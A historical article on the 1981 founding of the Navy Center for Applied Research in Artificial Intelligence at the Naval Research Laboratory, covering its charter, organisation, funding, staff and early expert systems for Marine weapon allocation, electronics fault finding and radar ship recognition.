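# The founding of the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence at the Naval Research Laboratory in 1981

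## Why the Navy created the Center and what its charter asked

The Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI, or "the Center") is a research group inside the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, D.C. The Navy started it in 1981 to turn artificial intelligence (AI) research it had already funded, much of it at universities, into military tools. In the first few years, the Center's staff wrote programs that helped Marines choose which weapons to fire at which targets, helped technicians find faults in electronic equipment, and summarized Navy messages.

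The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) opened in 1923, eight years after Thomas Edison told a newspaper that the government should have a great research laboratory. Its first two divisions worked on radio and underwater sound, and its engineers built the country's first practical radar. In 1946 the Navy moved it under the new Office of Naval Research, which also pays for basic research in universities, and NRL became the Navy's corporate laboratory, responsible for long-term research for the whole service. It had 3,136 civilian employees at the end of 1982 and a budget of $292.5 million for fiscal 1981 (Naval Research Laboratory, 1983). AI was new to NRL, and the same annual review left both AI and computing out of its list of fifteen broad fields of research, which ranged from sonar standards to weapons guidance, though it counted the Center among NRL's main facilities for information technology.

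### Artificial intelligence around 1981

In 1981, Avron Barr and Edward Feigenbaum defined AI as the part of computer science that designs systems with abilities people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and reasoning. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) repeats their definition. The Center's staff joked on a slide for Navy managers that there were as many definitions as practitioners, "and no one accepts anyone else's". The slide survives with the Intelligence Research & Development Council's *Artificial Intelligence Steering Group Meeting Minutes* (1984), which record a meeting at the Center on 18 June 1984 of a committee from the US intelligence agencies and armed services.

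The staff emphasized how AI differed from ordinary computing. Ordinary programs of the time did arithmetic, while AI programs worked on symbols that stood for things and their relations, and had to cope with knowledge that was often incomplete or a matter of opinion. The examples on the staff's slide were all civilian. MYCIN diagnosed blood infections, PROSPECTOR interpreted geological surveys for mining and oil companies, and R1 worked out computer configurations to fit customers' orders.

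Those three programs were expert systems: each applied a specialist's stored knowledge to one narrow problem. The usual way to store the knowledge was as production rules, which are if-then statements. An invented one for a repair shop might run:

> IF the power supply receives normal voltage AND it puts out no voltage, THEN the power supply is faulty.

The program keeps a list of facts about the case, some from its database and some from the user's typed answers. It compares the conditions of each rule with that list. When all the conditions of a rule match, the program carries out the "then" part, which here adds a new fact to the list. That fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule, perhaps one that tells the technician which part to replace. In this way the program works from symptoms to advice. The people writing the rules don't have to foresee every combination of symptoms, which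 was much of the appeal for a navy with many kinds of equipment.

The hard part of building an expert system was getting the rules. Alan Meyrowitz of the Office of Naval Research (ONR) described the process in the fourth 1982 issue of ONR's *Naval Research Reviews*. A builder questioned an expert about the facts and methods the expert routinely used, which could go on "tediously over several months or more", and then turned the answers into production rules. People in the field called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Meyrowitz had already raised it in that year's second issue as a problem that recurred across ONR's AI research, in robotics as well as in expert systems. The Center's staff listed it among their own technical issues in 1984.

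### From university research to military use

According to the minutes of the Intelligence Research & Development Council, the intelligence agencies' steering group, the Center had been started three years earlier to "bring to fruition" the AI research that the Navy had sponsored for 15 years and to apply the results to military problems. If the 15 years are counted back from 1981, the Navy's support would have begun around 1966.

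Much of the money had gone to basic science. The Office of Naval Research had contracted Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics at Carnegie-Mellon University, and Patrick Langley to extend BACON, a program that imitates the process of scientific discovery. Meyrowitz, introducing a paper by Simon in the office's journal, expected the project to yield new techniques for analyzing numerical data. He also reported substantial progress on subjects closer to a commander's needs, including programs that monitor large databases for signs of a coming crisis and programs that turn broad goals into schedules and supply movements. But he acknowledged that much of the work so far was so fundamental that civilian offices and factories would probably benefit too.

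A result like that was still far from a machine on a ship, and the Defense Department's budget reflected the gap by sorting research and development into numbered categories. Basic research (6.1) seeks knowledge without a particular product in view. In exploratory development (6.2), researchers test whether a piece of that knowledge can meet a military need, often by building something that works in the laboratory. Advanced development (6.3) produces hardware or software for trials closer to real service. The program numbers in the Department of the Navy's *Supporting Data for Fiscal Year 1983 Budget Estimates Descriptive Summaries* (1982) start with the matching digits: "Defense Research Sciences" is 61153N, "Surface/Aerospace Target Surveillance" is 62712N and "Advanced Computer Technology" is 63526N.

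The two early stages also had different sponsors. The title page of the Naval Postgraduate School's *A Summary of the Foundation Research Program* (1983) credits both a Chief of Naval Research and a Chief of Naval Development with supporting the school's work. Under such an arrangement a good idea can easily stall, because the professor's contract ends with a paper, while the command that buys equipment wants something whose cost and performance it can judge. The steering group's secretary placed the Center between the two, describing its work as mostly applied research and exploratory development, a transition from university research to military applications.

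"Bring to fruition" makes the research sound more mature than it was. In his 1982 article for the Office of Naval Research, Meyrowitz judged the state of the art "not sufficient" for the more sophisticated systems the Navy would need, for instance in command and control or logistics. One severe constraint was that existing expert systems could conveniently present only a single point of view, and he thought a system for equipment maintenance should do better. If he was right, the Center's staff could not simply adapt finished programs from universities and would have to do a fair amount of research themselves.

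### The charter and the sponsors

That may help explain why the charter reads more like a plan for a research institute than for a workshop. According to the Intelligence Research & Development Council's minutes, the Center was to establish "an AI laboratory of national stature" with an active program of visiting scientists from the military, universities and industry. The reported wording contains no mention of a weapon, ship or deadline. The visitors were probably meant to spread knowledge as well as add prestige, though the secretary did not say so. A university researcher who spent a year at the Center would bring methods along, and an officer assigned there could explain what the fleet needed and later take some of those methods back.

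The Center's slides are much more down to earth. One set comes from a presentation to the corporate board of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships. On it the staff sorted the Navy's AI programs by the problems they were supposed to solve:

| Aim | Programs listed under it |
|---|---|
| Increase readiness and reduce cost | Maintaining electronic equipment and writing code for automatic test equipment; decision support for combat management; training |
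| Reduce manpower requirements and operator overload | Automatic message handling; combining information from several sensors; operational planning; speech understanding |

Automatic test equipment runs programmed tests on electronic units to find faults. The staff said in the slides that they worked on it because the Navy lacked skilled technicians and the existing test equipment was costly, slow and rigid.

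NRL's funding partly explains why the charter and the slides differ in tone. NRL operated under an industrial fund, so it had to charge all its costs, including overhead, to research jobs that sponsors had ordered. Timothy Coffey, who became director of research in November 1982, wrote in the Naval Research Laboratory's review for that year that NRL marketed its product within the Navy and to other government agencies, and that sponsors could choose whether to fund it. He added that the sponsors' near-term requirements and NRL's duty to do long-term research were likely to conflict at any given time. The charter reflects the duty to do long-term research, while the slides reflect the sponsors' near-term requirements. The slides are good evidence of what the Center's staff thought Navy managers would pay for in 1984, but weaker evidence of what officials had in mind in 1981, because a presentation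 to a possible sponsor naturally focuses on the sponsor's problems.

In 1983 the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a body that coordinated the laboratories of the US armed services, endorsed the Center as the lead laboratory for military AI research. By June 1984 several projects with the other services had begun. It is unclear whether the endorsement brought any money or authority, since the only account of it is a brief one in the Intelligence Research & Development Council's minutes. Naval Research Laboratory's *90 Years of Innovation* later made the narrower claim that NRL is the Navy's lead laboratory in AI.

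The Center's director, Jude Franklin, told the steering group about two pieces of work suited to a lead laboratory. The first was a survey of the Defense Department's AI projects. The Joint Directors already had a report, and an update for fiscal 1984 would come out within a few months. The survey would normally exclude intelligence applications, which the steering group was covering in a separate report. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Defense Mapping Agency and the three services had replied to the group, and the National Security Agency was still finishing its reply. The second was a library of every AI report the Department had ever funded, which NRL would compile, with an index available over the ARPAnet, the Department's research computer network and a forerunner of the internet. The library was still a plan in June 1984, but it was a sensible one because the Center had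 to make use of fifteen years of other people's research, much of it scattered through contractors' reports.

### Later explanations and the missing founding papers

All of this comes from minutes that the secretary of an outside committee wrote three years after the founding, presumably from what Franklin told the visitors during their visit. The "charter" may be a paraphrase of a signed document or only Franklin's summary of what the Center was for. The minutes are still the earliest of these sources to give a reason for the founding, and that reason agrees with what Meyrowitz wrote in 1982 about the state of Navy-funded research.

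NRL later gave a different explanation in *A Timeline of NRL's Autonomous Systems Research*, published in its review for 2011. According to the entry for 1981, NRL created the Center because it realized how important AI would be to "more intelligent autonomous and human-centered systems". The entry doesn't mention university research or its transfer to military use. It also credits NRL with the initiative, whereas the secretary in 1984 did not name a founder.

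Autonomy does appear in the early documents. On a slide in the Intelligence Research & Development Council's minutes, the Center's staff listed about ten ways AI could make a difference to the Navy, including autonomous vehicles and smart weapons. Robotics was one of the two main parts of the Office of Naval Research's AI program in 1982. NRL already had some experience with the subject, having built an unmanned submersible in 1979 that steered itself with a navigation receiver and a preprogrammed microcomputer. But a chart of the Center's own projects has seven entries, among them maintenance, combat management and message automation, and none is a vehicle. The closest is "adaptive control". Autonomous vehicles seem to have been one of many possible uses of AI in 1984, and there is no sign that they were the reason the Navy created the Center.

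The "human-centered" half of the later explanation fits better in substance. The staff wrote in 1984 that AI stressed dealings between people and machines "that are comfortable and that create confidence", and the program for the Marines left the decision to its operator and gave warnings about the operator's plan. The phrase itself sounds more recent, and NRL uses it to describe the Center now. The Naval Research Laboratory's web page *Artificial Intelligence* says the Center has worked on autonomy and human-centered computing since 1981, and the laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence* lists human-machine teaming and autonomous systems among the Center's main efforts today.

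The minutes are a better guide than the timeline to the motives of 1981, because the timeline's subject probably shaped its explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory published the timeline to accompany a new building for research on autonomous systems, finished in January 2012, so the compilers had reason to describe each item in terms of autonomy. In their entry for 1985, they describe an expert system for equipment repair as "autonomously" determining the causes of a breakdown, although its job was to help the people doing the maintenance.

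The founding order, the names of the officials who decided on it and the Center's first budget have not been found. In the Department of the Navy's budget summaries for fiscal 1983, no title in the contents list for basic research and exploratory development mentions AI or the Center. The money may have come from a broader program, such as the one for command and control technology or the one that let laboratories choose their own exploratory work. *Index of Oral Histories Relating to Naval Research and Development* (Nowicke, Allison and Buchanan, 1985) lists Alan Berman among the people interviewed. Berman was NRL's director of research for fifteen years, until June 1982, and so held the post when the Center opened. The 1981 issues of the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews*, which the Office has put online, might contain an announcement of the Center.

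## The Center's place in the Laboratory and its early staff

The Naval Research Laboratory's *NRL Fact Book* (1983) includes an organization chart from about a year after the founding. Its figures are mostly for September 1982, the end of the fiscal year, though a few of the names are more recent.

Captain John McMorris shared responsibility for NRL with the civilian director of research, Timothy Coffey. Neither had been in his post at the start of 1981. Bruce Wald headed one of the four research directorates below them, the Space and Communications Technology Directorate, and J. R. Davis ran one of its three divisions, the Information Technology Division. Jude Franklin, who ran the Center, reported to Davis, as did the heads of four branches.

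| Unit of the Information Technology Division | Main subjects in 1983 |
|---|---|
| Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence | Natural language for automated message processing; combining information from several sensors; expert systems for decision aids and consultation |
| Communication Systems Engineering Branch | Network design; secure communication; speech processing; coding |
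| Transmission Technology Branch | Submarine and satellite communication; antennas |
| Integrated Warfare Technology Branch | Combat management information systems; command system design; countermeasures |
| Computer Science and Systems Branch | Software engineering; information theory; message processing |

The Center ranked as a branch, although it had "Navy" in its name and a charter to become a laboratory of national stature. Franklin was three levels below the director of research, in a directorate whose other two divisions worked on spacecraft and surveillance from space.

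### Why AI went to a communications division

The division's job was to collect, transmit and process information for military operations. Its managers had organized it around the technologies needed for a "combat management information system". The Fact Book doesn't define the phrase, but the branches' subjects make it fairly clear that it meant the radios, computers and displays through which a commander would learn what was happening in a battle and send orders.

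If a patrol aircraft's crew spotted an unknown ship, they would report it. The transmission branch worked on the links that would carry the report, and the communication branch worked on the coding that would keep it secret and readable. The integrated warfare branch studied the command system that would receive it. Someone still had to read the report, compare it with data from other sensors, and decide what to do. The Center's three subjects closely match these three tasks. Better radios would only have given the person reading the reports more to read, which is presumably why the Center's staff later promoted AI to Navy managers as a solution to operator overload.

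The match was not perfect. Two of the other branches worked on message processing and speech, which the Center's staff counted in 1984 among the uses of AI. The Center's project on repairing electronic equipment had little to do with managing a battle and may have begun because a sponsor wanted it.

NRL's list of research fields, like the chart, suggests that the Center was not set up mainly to make vehicles autonomous. The laboratory's annual review for 1982 had left AI out of a similar list, but the Fact Book includes "Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence" as one of ten broad fields. It puts autonomous vehicles under a different field, undersea technology. If they had been the Center's main purpose, one would expect the two subjects to be listed together.

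### From radio to computer science

Another, simpler reason to put AI in this division was that computer scientists already worked there. The Naval Research Laboratory's *History and Heritage* traces the Information Technology Division to NRL's original Radio Division. The Navy had formed that division by merging the Naval Radio Telegraphic Laboratory of 1908 and the Naval Aircraft Radio Laboratory of 1918.

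Wald's career shows how a radio organization came to do computer science. Wald joined the Radio Division's Countermeasures Branch in 1953 and developed receivers for intercepting signals and computers that simulated the receivers' performance. From 1957 to 1962 Wald led a group that applied digital technology to intercepting signals and finding the direction they came from. Wald then worked on automating Bulls Eye, a system for locating targets. In 1967 Wald founded the Information Systems Branch, which the Naval Research Laboratory described in 1983 as its "first computer science activity".

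Wald became superintendent of the Communications Sciences Division in 1972 and took charge of the whole directorate on 1 January 1980, after a period as acting director. Wald, who had started computer science at NRL, was therefore the executive two levels above the Center when it opened in 1981. No known document names Wald as a founder of the Center, but it would be surprising if Wald had no part in the decision.

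It is unclear when the division took its present name, so the Center may have spent its first months in a division called something else. The 1983 Fact Book uses the present name. The division was probably Wald's old Communications Sciences Division, since two of its branches still worked on communication links, but neither Wald's official biography nor NRL's history of the division mentions a renaming.

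### Staff, budget and sponsors

NRL published staff and budget figures for the division but not for the Center. The division had 147 permanent full-time civilians and an estimated $17.0 million in research and development funding for fiscal 1983, about 5 percent of the laboratory's total. It had more people than either of the directorate's other divisions but much less money. The Space Systems Division, with 135 people, expected $45.0 million, probably because satellites cost far more to build than software and radio equipment.

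The division was smaller two years later. The Naval Research Laboratory's *NRL Fact Book* (1985), current to 1 April of that year, lists 125 full-time civilians and a budget of $15.78 million for fiscal 1985. Staff had fallen by about 15 percent and the budget by about 7 percent before adjusting for inflation, though the earlier budget figure was an estimate and the two editions may have counted employees slightly differently. The Center may not have shrunk with the rest of the division. The 1985 list of the division's facilities includes an "Artificial Intelligence Computer Network" that is not on the 1983 list.

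All of this money came from sponsors. In fiscal 1982 NRL received $274.4 million in all, of which $268.1 million was for research and development:

| Source of research and development funds, fiscal 1982 | Millions of dollars | Share of all NRL funds |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research | 71.3 | 26.0% |
| Naval Electronic Systems Command | 54.7 | 19.9% |
| Naval Sea Systems Command | 24.8 | 9.0% |
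| Naval Air Systems Command | 23.3 | 8.5% |
| Chief of Naval Material | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| Other Navy | 56.9 | 20.7% |
| Other Defense Department | 23.8 | 8.7% |
| Outside the Defense Department | 11.7 | 4.3% |

The Office of Naval Research, NRL's parent organization, supplied only about a quarter of the Laboratory's money. The three systems commands, which buy the Navy's electronics, ships and aircraft, together supplied well over a third. NRL received $62.0 million for exploratory development, the category that best describes the Center's work, and slightly less for basic research. Many of NRL's customers therefore already paid for work like the Center's, which turned research into working prototypes.

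The Center's own sponsors fit this pattern. On slides kept with the Intelligence Research & Development Council's 1984 minutes, the staff listed the Naval Air Systems Command beside the expert system for maintaining electronic equipment, the Marine Corps beside decision support for combat, and the Joint Directors of Laboratories beside training. Speech understanding came under the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with the Naval Air Systems Command as a partner.

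The staff were also looking for more work. One set of slides lists "potential" programs with the Naval Electronic Systems Command in fault diagnosis, surveillance, target classification and battle group management. The command was an obvious one to approach because it was NRL's biggest customer after the Office of Naval Research. Three of the four proposals were close to projects the Center already had.

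The Office of Naval Research had paid for much of the university work that the Center was supposed to apply, but these slides don't list it beside any program. The Office may have supported basic research at the Center that the staff left out because it would not have interested the audience. Even so, by 1984 the Center seems to have relied on individual commands with specific problems for a good part of its work, which would have made it hard for Franklin to plan a research program of national stature several years ahead.

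### Franklin and the early staff

Jude Franklin is the only person the early documents identify as in charge of the Center. The 1983 Fact Book lists Franklin as "Administrator", while the intelligence committee's secretary wrote "Director" in June 1984. The difference may mean little. The leaders of the four neighboring branches all had the title "Head", so NRL apparently treated the Center as a special case but had not settled on a title for its leader.

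By April 1985 the title was "Manager" and the post was vacant, according to the Naval Research Laboratory's Fact Book for that year. Franklin must have given it up within about nine months of showing the intelligence committee around. The Fact Book gives no explanation and names no acting manager for the Center, although it lists W. D. Long as acting head of the integrated warfare branch. The vacancy may have been short, but it was probably a handicap for an organization that was less than four years old and depended on selling its work to sponsors.

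The committee's secretary also recorded that two researchers presented their projects at the June 1984 meeting. Elaine Marsh worked on the automatic handling of Navy messages, and Y. T. Chen worked on combining information from several sensors. "Chen" is probably the secretary's misspelling of "Chien".

James Slagle, Henry Hamburger and Frank Pipitone may also have been at the Center from the start. All three are associated with its first expert systems, but their arrival dates and positions are uncertain. Neither Fact Book lists them among the division's key personnel, though those lists include only managers, senior scientists and branch heads, so the three could have been on staff without appearing in them.

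The evidence that Randall Shumaker was on the early staff is weaker. *Randall Paul Shumaker, Ph.D., PE* (2019), a biography written for Shumaker's induction into a modeling and simulation hall of fame, describes earlier Navy research on automatic test equipment and a 1984 presentation to the armed services on using AI in maintenance. Both subjects are close to the Center's work. But the biography mentions no post at the Center, and the earliest NRL position it dates is chief information officer, from 1997 to 2002. Shumaker could have given the 1984 presentation while working elsewhere in the Navy.

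### The site at Bolling

The committee's secretary described the Center as "organizationally attached" to NRL but located on Bolling Air Force Base, which is next to the laboratory on the Potomac River in southwest Washington. NRL had a site of about five acres at Bolling for a cyclotron building. Whether the Center used that building or another on the base is unknown.

A shortage of decent space may explain the arrangement. In the 1985 Fact Book, NRL's managers complained that many of the laboratory's older buildings did not meet modern research standards, and that some were "temporary" structures from the Second World War. A new group that mainly needed offices and computers could move to another site far more easily than one with a wave tank or a particle accelerator. The location was also slightly better for a group hoping to work with the intelligence agencies, because the Defense Intelligence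 Agency had a new facility on the same base by 1984.

### The Center after the 1980s

The first firm figure for the Center's size comes from more than a decade after its founding, when *Information Technology Division's Technical Paper Abstracts* (Wiley, 1994) listed a staff of 35. The staff included civilian and military government employees, visiting scientists from universities and consultants from industry, so the exchange of people that the charter had called for was happening by then. The Center also ran a seminar series with outside speakers. The division had grown to more than 220 civilians in seven branches.

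The Center's research subjects had also changed. The 1983 entry for the Center did not include learning, but machine learning came first in Wiley's 1994 list. Many of the 1993 papers dealt with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, select the better ones and recombine them to make new candidates. Natural language and decision aids were still on the list, and robotics was new.

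By 1994 the Center's office code was 5510. The Information Technology Division had been code 7500 in both Fact Books, and in 1983 the codes beginning with 5 had belonged to the directorate for radar, acoustics and electronic warfare. NRL had evidently either moved the division to a different directorate or renumbered its directorates, but the Center stayed in the same division.

In the preface to the National Research Council's *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence* (1997), a panel that had met at NRL's request in 1992 called the laboratory's AI group the only government laboratory of its kind. The panel also wrote that NRL had established it "some 20 years ago". Counting from the panel's meetings gives about 1972, and counting from publication gives 1977, both earlier than 1981. The panel's date may be a mistake. But Wald and Alan Berman, NRL's former director of research, were both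 members of the board that oversaw the panel, so the panel may instead have been counting AI work at NRL from before the Center existed. The 1984 minutes and NRL's own later publications agree that the Center dates from 1981.

The Center is still a branch of the Information Technology Division, according to the Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI)*. It now has sections for adaptive, intelligent, interactive and perceptual systems, and researchers often work across them. AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics, has quoted David Aha as the Center's director, the same title that the intelligence committee's secretary gave Franklin in 1984.

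## The first expert systems: weapon allocation, fault finding and ship recognition

At the June 1984 meeting, Jude Franklin described three expert systems to the intelligence committee. One helped Marines assign weapons to targets, one helped technicians find faults in electronic equipment, and one helped radar operators recognize ships. All three were prototypes that advised a person, and the staff had to find a way for each to reason from incomplete or doubtful evidence.

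### BATTLE: assigning weapons to targets

A Marine fire control officer receives reports of troop movements and decides which artillery units fire at which targets, with what ammunition and for how many volleys. The workload varies widely. According to JAYCOR's *Knowledge Engineering for the Marine Artillery Consultant Decision Aid* (1985), a contractor's final report to NRL, a program could help at busy times by condensing the information or doing some of the officer's tasks, though less efficiently.

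The Center's program for allocating weapons was BATTLE. Forward observers with digital terminals supplied its information, according to *Decision support system for fire support command and control*, an NRL text on the program. *An Expert System for a Resource Allocation Problem* (Slagle and Hamburger, 1985) divided the work into two phases.

In the first phase BATTLE estimated how effective each weapon would be against each target. It used a network of linked statements that a military expert had built in advance. Some links were logical, some used probabilities, and some used formulas of the expert's own. When BATTLE needed more facts, it asked the user, and it chose its questions by "merit":

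> merit = expected change in the conclusion ÷ expected cost of getting the answer

A question that an observer can answer in seconds may therefore come before a more important one that would take ten minutes. Slagle and Gaynor reported in *Expert System Consultation Control Strategy* that merit let a commander respond quickly with the most pertinent information.

In the second phase, BATTLE looked for the plan that would destroy the most target value on average. It had to compare whole plans because the best target for each weapon depends on what the other weapons fire at. Suppose two guns each have a 60 percent chance of destroying any target, and there are two targets, worth 100 and 50 points. Considered alone, each gun does best against the first target, with an expected gain of 60 points. But if one gun fires at that target, the other adds an expected 24 points by firing at it too, compared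 with 30 by firing at the second target.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of weapons. Suppose each of 10 weapons can fire at one of 9 targets or hold back. Each weapon then has 10 options, which makes 10^10 possible plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would need almost three hours to check them all, and an eleventh weapon would multiply the time by ten.

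BATTLE avoided most of this work by building only parts of the tree of possible plans. Slagle and Hamburger used the effectiveness estimates from the first phase to decide which branches to try first and which to drop. Suppose the program has found a plan worth 80 points and then reaches a partial plan in which the first five weapons gain 40. If the other five could add at most 30, even if each had its best target to itself, no completion of that plan can score more than 70, so the program can discard all 100,000 completions unexamined. Finding a good plan early lets the program discard more.

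Better heuristics (rules of thumb for guiding the search) cut the time for an allocation from over 45 minutes to less than one second, according to the Intelligence Research & Development Council's minutes. The minutes don't record the number of weapons and targets or whether the faster version found equally good plans. A plan that took 45 minutes would be useless to an officer whose targets were moving, so the improvement probably decided whether BATTLE was worth showing to Marines. JAYCOR's programmers also added an alarm that stopped the search after a set time and displayed the best plan found so far.

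JAYCOR had started with a separate program, the Marine Artillery Consultant. It relied on tables drawn from interviews with Marines and from a military manual on the effects of munitions. When the programmers switched to a new effectiveness formula without rescaling the tables, one exponent always came out above 80 and the answers varied wildly. They fixed the tables, and later worked on combining the program's mathematics with BATTLE's features for questioning users and explaining results. Marines tried the software as it developed, and the programmers generally changed or removed the parts the Marines disliked. In September 1983 the Center showed the artillery program, with a new color map display, to the Chief of Naval Research. It is unknown whether Marines ever used either program in a field exercise.

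Franklin told the committee that industry had no truly domain-independent expert system, one that could work on a new subject without being rebuilt. Franklin regarded BATTLE as a general system for allocating resources, and the Center planned to study other uses for it. The staff later built the ship recognition program on BATTLE's method for updating probabilities.

### Finding faults in electronic equipment

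Cantone, Pipitone and colleagues designed IN-ATE, the Center's first published maintenance project, to guide a novice technician through each step of a repair (*Model-Based Probabilistic Reasoning for Electronics Troubleshooting*, 1983). After every test, the program updated its estimate of which components were good and which were bad.

Suppose a signal passes through a receiver, then an amplifier, then a display. If the signal is bad where it leaves the amplifier, the fault is probably in the amplifier or the receiver. If the signal is good there but the screen is blank, the fault is probably in the display. An expert technician could write the rules for revising the likely location of the fault after each test, or a "rule generator" could approximate them from a block diagram of the equipment and the failure rates of its components. The generator was an early attempt to get around the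 knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

The program also had to choose the next test. One way is to measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. If the possible faults have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With four equally likely faults, and only one of them present, the entropy is 2 bits. The value of a test is the amount by which it can be expected to reduce this number:

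| What the test separates | Average uncertainty left | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Two faults from the other two | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One fault from the other three | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |

The even split is better when all four components are equally likely to fail. But if one component fails three times as often as each of the others, the probability that it is the faulty one is one half, and the probability for each of the others is one sixth. Testing that component alone then yields one bit of information, while a two-and-two split yields only 0.92. This is why failure rates were worth including in the block diagram.

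de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, who worked outside the Center, chose measurements by this principle, and the Center's staff used entropy in their later troubleshooting program. IN-ATE's first method was a little different. It adapted the kind of search that game-playing programs use to look several moves ahead, with test results in place of an opponent's moves, and it took into account the cost of each test, the chances of each result and how close the technician was to a solution.

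The time each test takes can change the order of the tests. If the test that gains 1 bit takes ten minutes because the technician has to remove a panel, and the one that gains 0.81 takes two minutes, the second gains about four times as much per minute. By 1984 the maintenance system took into account the cost, set-up and risk of a test, according to the staff's slides. It was also "mixed-initiative", meaning that the program recommended tests but the technician could take the lead.

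The same reasoning could produce code for automatic test equipment. The program could work out in advance what to do after each pass or fail, producing a branching tree of tests that a machine could follow without a technician to answer questions. Existing machines already ran such trees, but engineers had to write them when the equipment was designed, and keeping them up to date was expensive.

### The Fault Isolation Shell

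The maintenance work led to the Fault Isolation Shell (FIS), which the staff also called the Fault Isolation System. A shell is an expert system without the specialist knowledge, which users add for their own equipment. *The FIS Electronics Troubleshooting System* (Pipitone, 1986) had introduced it as FIS by July 1986. Pipitone and Michael Marrone had both worked on IN-ATE, so FIS was probably its successor.

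In *Transitioning Expert System Technology*, a retrospective from about 1992, Davis, Meyrowitz and Shumaker gave the reasons for building a shell. They argued that ordinary if-then rules had failed on large electronic systems. The Navy used several hundred different systems, too many to build a separate expert system for each, and some had no human expert to question. Even an expert could not list every symptom and its cause for a very large system, and gaps in the rules left the technician with a long list of possible faults.

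FIS instead used a causal model, which describes how a fault in one part of the equipment affects the others. In *Creation, Validation, Testing, and Data Management of a Knowledge Base*, Molnar (1990) explained the rules that make up such a model. A module's output can be bad because the module itself has failed or because it received a bad signal. When a test fails, the program can follow the connections backward and list every module whose failure could have caused the bad reading. More tests shorten the list. The rules still have an if-then form, but an engineer can derive them from the circuit diagram without having seen the equipment break down.

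Developing FIS took about three years, and the staff spent another year and a half testing and refining it, preparing training materials and moving it to other computers. The sponsors organized a year-long trial at five sites. Each site received a portable workstation with FIS already installed, because most problems reported in earlier trials had involved installation and operating systems. The staff also provided training, manuals and a worked example. Davis and colleagues found the sites' evaluations useful and refined the program further, but they gave no figures for repair times or for how often FIS found the right fault.

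The staff had designed FIS mainly for large systems such as radar and sonar (DeJong, Pipitone and Spears, 1990, *FIS*). Joseph Molnar, from a neighboring branch of the Information Technology Division, tested it on one unit of a ship's sonar. The unit had more than 100 replaceable modules, and describing it took 600 tests and over 3,000 rules, ten times as many rules as any previous FIS model. The program slowed down, so Molnar's group had to split the knowledge into 12 parts, one for each function of the unit, and add another program that used indicator lights and built-in tests to select which part to load.

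Molnar's group tried the system with the sonar at a Navy center in New London, Connecticut. They learned there that a single indicator light was a more powerful test than they had realized from the technical description. Technicians had not yet tried the system in the field by late 1990.

The causal model also didn't remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An engineer still had to trace every connection on the diagrams and type it in. Barclay and Molnar (1994) called this tedious and error-prone in *An Integrated Knowledge Acquisition and Database Management System*, and thought it made FIS less usable. They wrote a program that automatically generated the rules from modules and connections the engineer drew on a screen. The Center had largely replaced the long questioning of experts with the long reading of diagrams, which was progress for a navy short of experts.

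### Recognizing ships on radar

The third system worked with inverse synthetic aperture radar, which uses a ship's own motion to make a picture of it. As a ship pitches, the top of its mast moves faster than its deck and causes a larger shift in the frequency of the returning signal. The radar sorts the echoes by distance, which gives their position along the ship, and by frequency shift, which gives their height, to produce a rough side view. At other angles and with other motions, the picture may look more like a view from above.

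These pictures were noisy, and the brightness of an echo could vary greatly even between similar viewing angles. The staff thought traditional statistical pattern recognition was poorly suited to the pictures on its own. They wanted to automate what they could and have the operator judge the rest by eye. A program would then combine the operator's observations as an expert analyst would. They hoped to get the program to the fleet soon.

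*Probabilistic Reasoning About Ship Images* (Booker and Hota, 1988) described how the prototype reasoned. An analyst chose ten classes of warship that are easy to confuse and scored the features of each from 0 (never visible) to 10 (always visible). For example, the Virginia class scored 10 for a square stern and 0 for a round one, while the Belknap class scored the reverse. The program linked observations to features, features to major parts of the ship, and those parts to the ship's class. Each link had two probabilities, one for when the evidence was true and one for when it was false. If the operator was unsure, the program used a value between the two.

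The slides in the Intelligence Research & Development Council's minutes include a session with the ship recognition program from 1 December 1983. The operator entered "image84" and answered each question with a number, apparently on a scale from −5 for a firm no to 5 for a firm yes. The first question was whether the ship had isolated directors (devices for aiming weapons) in front of the bridge, with a steady taper. The operator answered −3. The program then rated the Long Beach as unlikely but gave no judgment for or against the other nine classes.

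The operator's second answer, a 5 for a gap between the rear mast and the rear block of superstructure, was far more informative. The program now rated the Coontz class as "strongly" suspected and all the others as doubtful. Another 5, for isolated directors on the rear superstructure, reduced the doubt about the California class to slight. The operator then answered no to masts of equal height, which counted heavily against the Belknap, Truxtun and Virginia classes, and no to a rear mast on top of the superstructure, which nearly eliminated the California. After a sixth question, about the line of the deck, Coontz scored 4.999935 and California, in second place, scored −4.841409.

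Six judgments about a poor picture hardly justify that much certainty. The method relied on strong independence assumptions, so if one blur misled the operator on two questions, the program could count the same mistake twice. The session was also unusually clear-cut. In the test the staff reported in 1984, the top class scored only about 1.7 on average, even when the program was right.

The program ranked the correct class first in 85 of that test's 101 images, or 84 percent. It was right on 39 of the 52 views from above and 46 of the 49 from the side. Guessing among ten classes would have been right about 10 percent of the time. When the program was wrong, its top score averaged slightly below zero, and the next class scored almost as high. An operator could therefore often have seen that the answer was doubtful, which matters nearly as much as the success rate when a program only gives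 advice.

The test was still much easier than the job at sea, because the true class was always one of the ten. The staff listed 18 more images of ships outside the ten classes, but it is unclear how the program handled them. Another slide contains a complaint about a system that had been tested only on high-quality images and didn't allow for the user's observations. The system isn't named, but the complaint fits an earlier automatic classifier much better than this program, which depended on the operator's answers.

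### The Bayesian Reasoning Tool

The prototype was hard to maintain because it contained 2,726 related probabilities, many of which had to change whenever the analyst refined the description of a ship. The staff built a spreadsheet to keep track of them. The method also allowed only true-or-false statements, so it couldn't properly represent the fact that a stern has exactly one shape.

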